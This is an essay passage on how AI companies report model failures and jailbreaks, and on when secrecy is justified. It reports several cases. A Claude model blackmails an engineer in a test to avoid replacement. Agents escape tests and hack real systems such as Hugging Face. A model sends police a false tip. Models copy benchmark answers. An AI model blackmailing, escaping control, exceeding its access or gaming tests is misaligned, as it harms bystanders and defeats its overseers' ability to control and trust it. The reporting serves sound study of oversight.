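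Anthropic tested the claim about other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Few people had that report. Amazon said it doesn't share details of its security discussions with governments, and the official order gave no specifics.

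Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method. It stopped more than 99% of attempts but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. Fable 5 was available again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

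Based on the evidence from Anthropic and the letter's signatories, this was a minor jailbreak, and the usual private report with time for a repair would have dealt with it. Under the clearinghouse plan, the government would still have heard about it, but Anthropic would have received the same details at the same time. A company that expects one report to shut down its main product also has a strong reason not to invite reports.

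### A severity scale

Anthropic did the opposite and opened a new channel through which anyone can send it jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, without applying or signing an NDA. It doesn't pay for them, but researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies about the same jailbreak. These terms are close to the normal ones for reporting a software vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the biological programme to pressure on Anthropic to prove, after the suspension, that it could handle such reports. Their explanation is plausible, because biological jailbreaks are no less dangerous and Anthropic still keeps them under an NDA.

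Software companies had a further advantage over Anthropic in June, a common scoring system for the severity of vulnerabilities. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted an equivalent for hacking-related jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds up the results:

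- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If the answer is not at all, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the method.

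The assessor may raise the final level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a popular open source logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests of other models were right, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers little or nothing new and belongs at or near the bottom of the scale.

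This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model. It is less useful for judging the danger from all models together, since a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases something equally capable, even though attackers can still do as much as before. A method scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, but somebody else may find it independently, as happens with software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale and want other companies to help extend it beyond hacking. With such an extension, the biologist could at least dispute a low grade by pointing to a published criterion.

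### What incident databases miss

The biologist found her jailbreak before it hurt anyone. When an AI system has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, the event is called an incident, and several organisations keep public records of incidents. The AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC gather publicly reported harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors incidents and hazards. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects cases that users send in, including flaws that have not yet harmed anyone.

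These records let a developer or regulator look up what has gone wrong before, which the hospitals with a Therac-25 could not do. But they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, since somebody who loses money after bad advice may never learn that an AI model was involved. The OECD and AIAAIC have each devised their own categories of harm, so their figures can't simply be added together. The databases also don't record how many people used a system without trouble, so, like NASA's reports from pilots, they can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common.

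Reports may also fail to reach the people who could act on them. The survey by Longpre and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID had no arrangement for passing reports to other organisations. NASA's analysts, by contrast, send an alert to whoever can remove the hazard.

The largest gap in reporting is probably near misses. Pilots report their own to NASA because they get some protection from punishment in return, but a lawyer who finds and deletes a chatbot's invented cases before a hearing gains nothing by reporting them to a database.

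## What do AI developers disclose about their own models' failures?

AI companies see far more near misses than their customers do. They put each model through huge numbers of tests and keep records of what it did. Outsiders can't search those records, so they learn about most failures only if the company notices them and decides to publish.

### System cards and risk reports

The best-known publication is the system card, a document that a company releases with a new model and that sometimes runs to more than a hundred pages. It describes the company's tests, how the model behaved in them and which safeguards the company added. Companies include embarrassing results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test set in a fictional office, where the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model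 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

The company chooses the tests, however, and decides which models get a system card. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. A model that a company uses only internally may never get a card either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI had never intended to release.

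Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it presents evidence and arguments about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld some passages from the public but showed them to its technical employees and promised them to some outside reviewers, whom it asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Other readers have to trust those reviewers to object if the cuts were not.

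Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, so an incident can easily happen between reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to fill this gap. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Misalignment roughly means behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for employees to report safety problems internally. A public framework is of little use if the people who write the reports never hear about the problem, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

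Companies sometimes publish their testing tools too. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open source program in which one AI model plays a user and tries to provoke another into bad behaviour, while a third grades the conversation. Anyone with access to a model can run Petri on it and compare the results with the developer's claims. But Petri can't show what the model has already done inside the company.

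### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. They published their findings simultaneously in August.

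Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulations where they could help with misuse, flatter a deluded user, sabotage a task or resist being shut down. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. The reasoning model o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. They therefore made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models but were less useful.

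The result for GPT-4.1 is the best argument for such exchanges, since it gave the public information about a model for which OpenAI had published no system card. A rival also has no reason to avoid tests that a model is likely to fail, but it has a reason to choose tests that its own models pass, and each company had been using its own tests to improve its models. The figures don't show how often these failures happen in real use. OpenAI said the tests were meant to find "model propensities", the kinds of bad behaviour a model might show, and Anthropic's researchers called the science of this testing "new and far from mature".

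The companies don't appear to have repeated the exchange. Competition may be one reason. A few weeks before they published their results, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. Researchers can also test a rival's public models without an agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Its authors include staff of Anthropic and of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. But without the other company's cooperation, testers can't have its outer safeguards switched off. Testing also doesn't reveal what has gone wrong inside the other company, even when that company cooperates.

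### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes failures of Claude models during tests and everyday work at the company. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data when access required a token or a fee.

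The most widely reported case was a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks for itself on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have information about the case and had seen someone matching the description in the area. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic published its report two days later.

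Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, and another nine to tell them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described the authorities as criticising Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, but most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip and was a failure of monitoring. Nine days is short by the standards of software disclosure, but there was no patch to wait for, and the police needed only a telephone call to discard the tip. Anthropic may have spent those days looking for similar cases, but it could still have called the police first.

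Another case took longer to come out. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first. Officials had not processed any of the applications.

The police heard on Wednesday, the State Department on Thursday and the White House task force on AI apparently on Friday, the day of publication. Telling the affected organisations before the public is normal in coordinated disclosure.

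Anthropic did not name the organisations, saying it wanted to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. It said it had left out other details for the same reason. Concern about vulnerabilities makes sense for the server with a flaw, but it doesn't apply to a tip form that worked as its designers intended. The secrecy didn't last, because the Philadelphia police and a State Department official confirmed their own cases almost at once.

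The report did include enough about the tip for readers to judge it. Anthropic printed what the model had written, except the street name, and pointed out that the web page contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match. It also admitted that it had instructed the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

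Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. It announced three of those incidents on 30 July. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies had noticed until Anthropic told them, so Anthropic could probably have kept the break-ins secret.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for signs that Claude had reached the real Internet missed a fourth incident, from January. That search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The review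 was useful even before METR read any transcripts, because preparing for it made Anthropic check its own files again.

AISI, an outside tester, reported a further case before Anthropic did. It announced on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed more than eleven weeks later, alongside an independent report. When outside testers publish their own findings, the public doesn't have to wait for the developer.

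### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped onto the Internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test. They were working as agents, which means they carried out long tasks without a person directing each step. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

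| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the Internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server, shut it down and reported the flaw they had used to JFrog, the company that made the software. |
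| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

OpenAI told Hugging Face what its agents had done on the day it found out, and told the public the next day. But silence would have been risky by then. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosures were slower, but they are better evidence of willingness to report a failure that nobody else has noticed.

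The more serious delay came before the attack. On 6 July, OpenAI followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure and told JFrog about the vulnerability in JFrog's software. But in its account, OpenAI does not mention warning anyone outside the company about the agents that had found and exploited the vulnerability. Its incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

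Agents had already used some Hugging Face users' exposed tokens in May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. If someone had noticed and reported it, Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens and watched for similar activity.

The details came out gradually. By late July OpenAI had said that it had deactivated its unnamed model, which it called "an internal-only prototype", but Fortune (2026) pointed out that other models might also have been involved. The technical report names two sources of the attack, the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, METR's independent investigation found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, when people had previously believed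 it was one or two.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several other corrections to the published accounts, and argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting and that silently changing a claim would be a failure. This is fair, since a company that waited until it was sure of every detail would have left Hugging Face uninformed for weeks. Still, the difference between two agents and 700 is very large, and readers are fortunate that somebody outside OpenAI could examine the evidence.

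### Sharing among companies

A company can also warn its competitors without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has had an agreement to do this since March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing*, a page on the forum's site, explains that members share vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data. They also share information about threats, which may include likely attackers and their methods, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Finally, they share information about "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

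This makes good sense for a universal jailbreak, because if the same wording works on several companies' models, each can block it before the method becomes public. The arrangement resembles Openwall's private list for Linux distributors. But reports to that list have to be made public afterwards, and Openwall publishes how many it received and how long they stayed secret.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes far less. Its *Progress Update* says the Forum spent the previous year designing and setting up its sharing arrangements, with a focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a hearing in June that the Forum publishes information about risks and safety practices on its website and keeps a separate private channel for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the agreement exists and what it covers,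 but not whether a particular jailbreak went through the channel, how quickly the members acted on it, or whether one of them withheld its worst findings. The Forum could answer some of these questions by publishing yearly totals, which would not help an attacker.

The channel also doesn't reach people outside it. Hugging Face needed to hear from OpenAI directly, and the Philadelphia police needed to hear from Anthropic. The Forum's members may also choose to brief governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings to a government agency about a new capability or an early test result. These may be informal and shaped by what both sides find useful. The Forum argues that companies need clearer legal protection if they are to share more.

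### Reasons to keep quiet

Companies rarely admit to hiding a failure, so there is little direct evidence of their motives, but there is much better evidence of how disclosure can harm them.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Competition better explains why a company would withhold how it builds a model than why it would withhold how the model fails. But a full account of a failure may reveal something about the training that caused it, and a company that admits its failures may lose customers to one that doesn't. Leveson and Turner made the same point about the makers of medical machines.

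Anthropic's October report shows how disclosure can damage a company's reputation. Anthropic found and reported the incidents itself. Within hours the White House task force was describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and newspapers around the world were writing about the false murder tip. A company that never checked its logs after its model did something similar would have had no bad publicity.

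Lawsuits can penalise record-keeping more directly. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging negligence among other things. Relying partly on the company's own moderation data, their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, yet the company had not stepped in. Flagging dangerous conversations is a good safety measure, but the flags can also prove that the company knew of a danger. Lawyers who think only about the next lawsuit may therefore advise a company to monitor less closely or keep fewer records. But courts need such records, without which the parents could hardly have tested what OpenAI knew.

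Regulators' investigations have a similar effect. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies, which had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The investigations may be justified, but if regulators mainly investigate the companies that publish, others will publish less. American aviation dealt with this problem by giving pilots some protection when they report their own mistakes.

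The companies may also worry that talking to each other could break competition law. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

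Altman's view is more convincing for most safety findings. The lawsuit is about slowing development, which could leave customers with worse products. Two companies that exchange a jailbreak so that both can block it aren't agreeing on prices or release dates. The risk grows if they also agree that neither will release a model until both have solved a problem. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use that guidance to state that sharing facts about a flaw is lawful.

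The main reply to all these reasons is that a hidden failure is likely to happen again elsewhere, because AI companies build similar models and test them in similar ways. For example, when researchers tried scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test on other developers' models, those models would sometimes blackmail people too. In 2026, models broke into real systems during hacking tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced three break-ins that it had found by going back through its old tests. It had missed a fourth, and all four happened in tests built by the same outside firm, which had connected Claude to the real Internet by mistake.

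Anthropic could have found its January break-in months earlier if it had known what to look for, and OpenAI might have stopped its tests on 27 June if another company had already published a similar case. A company that stays quiet avoids some bad publicity, but the next failure may harm a competitor or a bystander like Hugging Face. Since no single company suffers all the harm its silence causes, companies that disclose voluntarily will tend to disclose less than the public needs.

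### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has applied since January 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law but kept its shorter deadline. The comparison below also includes the European Union's AI Act, but only its rules for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

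| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| **What companies report** | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody | Much the same | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property |
| **To whom** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
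| **By when** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| **What the public sees** | Companies' safety plans and model reports; an anonymised yearly summary of incidents | Companies' safety plans; a yearly report from the new office | No incident reports as a rule; under the code, summaries of safety documents in some cases |
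| **What companies may leave out of published documents** | Trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety | Much the same | Under the code, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

None of these laws gives the public a prompt account of a particular incident. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that California will publish only anonymised summaries. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warned that the public might have no access to the companies' reports, and the law exempts those reports from the state's rules on public records. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.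 Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

These limits are reasonable for an unrepaired flaw, but they last long after a repair. A hospital or a rival developer can't learn what went wrong from a yearly total. In California, the public can at least see where a company has redacted its safety documents, because the company must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. The company must also keep the full version for five years.

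The definitions matter even more than the deadlines. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so the Hugging Face attack doesn't qualify on that ground. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack meets that definition. The false murder tip clearly falls outside the law, even though a real police force received it.

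Besides accidents, California requires large developers to report summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They may submit these confidentially, according to Sidley's copy of the bill. This could cover a research prototype that never gets a system card. But officials would still be reading the company's own assessment, which could miss a problem, as OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the message board in early July.

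Europe's rule is broader in some ways, since serious property damage can count even if nobody is hurt. The voluntary code that accompanies the act gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the act. If they are right, the act does not cover the most capable models while companies are testing them before release.

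The US government has asked for more disclosure than the state laws require. After Anthropic's October report, the White House task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement. Its published statement also did not define "incident", so a company can't tell whether the word covers every unwanted form submission or only something like a break-in. Members of Congress have since proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but Transformer reported on 4 December that none had become law.

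On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments fall under a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. If the auditors can read a company's logs and interview its staff, they could find what a public report leaves out, such as an alert that on-call staff decided to ignore. Customers and other developers would benefit only if the auditors, the government or the company shared the findings with them.

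## Which AI safety findings have a good case for secrecy?

To make a good case for keeping a finding secret, a company has to show that publishing it would hurt people outside the company, and that secrecy would prevent the harm for long enough to matter. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may explain why a company keeps quiet about its models' failures, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to approve of the secrecy.

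### Bostrom on dangerous knowledge

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by what the information consists of. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, are a data hazard. A general idea can be dangerous without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible. Pointing to facts that are already public can be an attention hazard, because an attacker has many ways to do harm and a list of the most effective ones shortens the search. A chatbot's advice can therefore be harmful even if all of it is already on the Internet.

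Bostrom also gave reasons to distrust secrecy. Clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it, as when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and made it a bestseller. Restrictions on information have often served special interests, and in many cases the best response to a hazard is to do nothing. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, so his catalogue helps a developer recognise a danger but not judge how much it matters.

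In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he came closer to a recommendation by separating the things a developer might be open about. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. He thought openness about capabilities (what AI systems can do and may soon do, rather than how to build them) would have mixed effects. It would help governments and the public prepare, but might also spur on rivals.

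He worried more about the long-run effects of publishing code and scientific methods, because it would bring more developers to the front of the race at once. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to add after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a year's lead has time to add it, but one with a three-week lead has to skip it or let a less careful rival go first.

Bostrom saw one large benefit in letting outsiders examine the technology. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He also thought that if advanced AI is decades away, publishing something today does little harm, because it will have spread by then anyway. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2017, because AI models can now find critical flaws in the software that runs much of the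 Internet.

### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was the best-known early attempt to hold back an AI model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced the model, which was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

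OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November, and let outside partners study the biggest ones before their public release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

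This doesn't prove that the fear was mistaken, because until then the public had only had the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also doesn't prove that the delay prevented anything. Others quickly replicated the model. By August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported conversations with more than five groups that had done so, none of which had yet published a full-sized copy. According to CSET, an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. The two master's students who criticised OpenAI did publish theirs. The secret lasted several months largely because most of the people who could have ended it chose to cooperate, which attackers would not have done.

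Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its results harder to check. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, though they didn't think this model was especially dangerous. Oren Etzioni, whose institute released its own language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and somebody had to create them. OpenAI's release was a useful example because outsiders measured each version before the next one went out, and OpenAI published their findings.

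### Research that MIRI kept to itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked on the theory of how to make a highly capable AI system do what its designers intend. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

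MIRI's main worry was that a theory of controllable AI might also show people how to build more powerful AI. It illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for every result, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory helped researchers invent programs that recognise cats in photographs, though it can't do this on its own. MIRI could not tell which example its own ideas would resemble.

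MIRI also had other reasons for the policy. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided certain lines of thought when they expected to publish, and said they could think more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time and helped few readers. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

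Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the secret project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, did not know whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research in general had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and turned to informing policymakers and the public.

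Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, but it made the failure less useful to everyone else. Outsiders can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right, and somebody may spend years on the same idea without knowing that MIRI has already tried it. Setting a fixed date to reconsider each secret would reduce this problem, since a theory that hasn't worked is less likely to be dangerous. MIRI also required researchers to have a reason for sharing a result, but not for withholding one. A small group with untested theories can perhaps justify that, but it would be a bad rule for a company whose findings concern a product that millions of people already use.

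### Details that would help build weapons

A company that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons may end up with correct instructions for making them. No patch can make those instructions safe, so the company doesn't need to set a date for publishing them.

Secrecy is useful only if it has something to protect. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, and hiding another copy would achieve nothing. But a model's explanation of which published steps tend to go wrong, and how to get around those problems, could save an attacker months even if every fact in it was already public.

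If a company deletes one paragraph from an otherwise complete report, readers can see where the valuable part was. A standard form that omits the same types of detail every time reveals less.

### Jailbreaks that still work

Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak on the day it appears online, so the company needs some time to block it before it is published. The embargo formula can be used to estimate how long secrecy protects users. In 2025 OpenAI took at most 45 days to mitigate one jailbreak of ChatGPT. Nobody has measured how quickly attackers rediscover jailbreaks, but if they would have needed 30 days on average to find this one, keeping it secret for 45 days would have protected users for about 23 of them. If OpenAI had taken six months, secrecy would have protected users for only about another week, and for the other five months attackers would have known about the jailbreak while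 the public did not.

Secrecy also helps less when jailbreaks are plentiful, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found them to be in some leading models. An attacker is unlikely to find the same jailbreak a researcher reported, but doesn't need it when there are so many others to find. An embargo therefore helps most when a model's safeguards are already hard to beat.

The embargo should end once the affected companies have blocked the jailbreak or a deadline has passed. Even then, any instructions for a weapon should stay secret, and so should the exact wording of a jailbreak that would still extract them from another model.

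### Questions that a model could learn

Publishing a test question can ruin the test, even though reading the question usually harms no one. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem came from a real request for a change to one of 12 open source projects. A model received the description and the old code and had to write a patch, and hidden checks then accepted or rejected it. The checks were hidden only from the model and only during the test, and the original patches had been on the Internet for years.

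OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described how the company looked for signs that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5 questioned three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original patches or the exact wording of some problem descriptions. Google's model recited details of one problem and its solution when GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID.

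Many of the checks were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some checks rejected correct patches for not using a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a model could pass only by guessing or remembering the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred from memory to the release notes that contained the missing name. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

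An inflated score on a safety test could be dangerous. Suppose someone publishes a test made up of 200 requests for help with crimes, and the requests end up in a model's training data along with suitable refusals. The model may learn to refuse those 200 requests but still comply with new ones, and anyone who relies on its score will think it is safer than it is.

A model can also look up published answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type, after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently also looking for test answers.

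OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and marking them with canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that developers can search for to remove a document from their training data. Canary strings work only if every developer checks for them. OpenAI has also begun to rely more on tests that experts write privately. These questions need to stay secret while the test is in use, and any that are themselves dangerous need to stay secret afterwards. Publishing the rest once the test is retired would let others judge how reliable the old scores were.

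### How an outsider can check a private test

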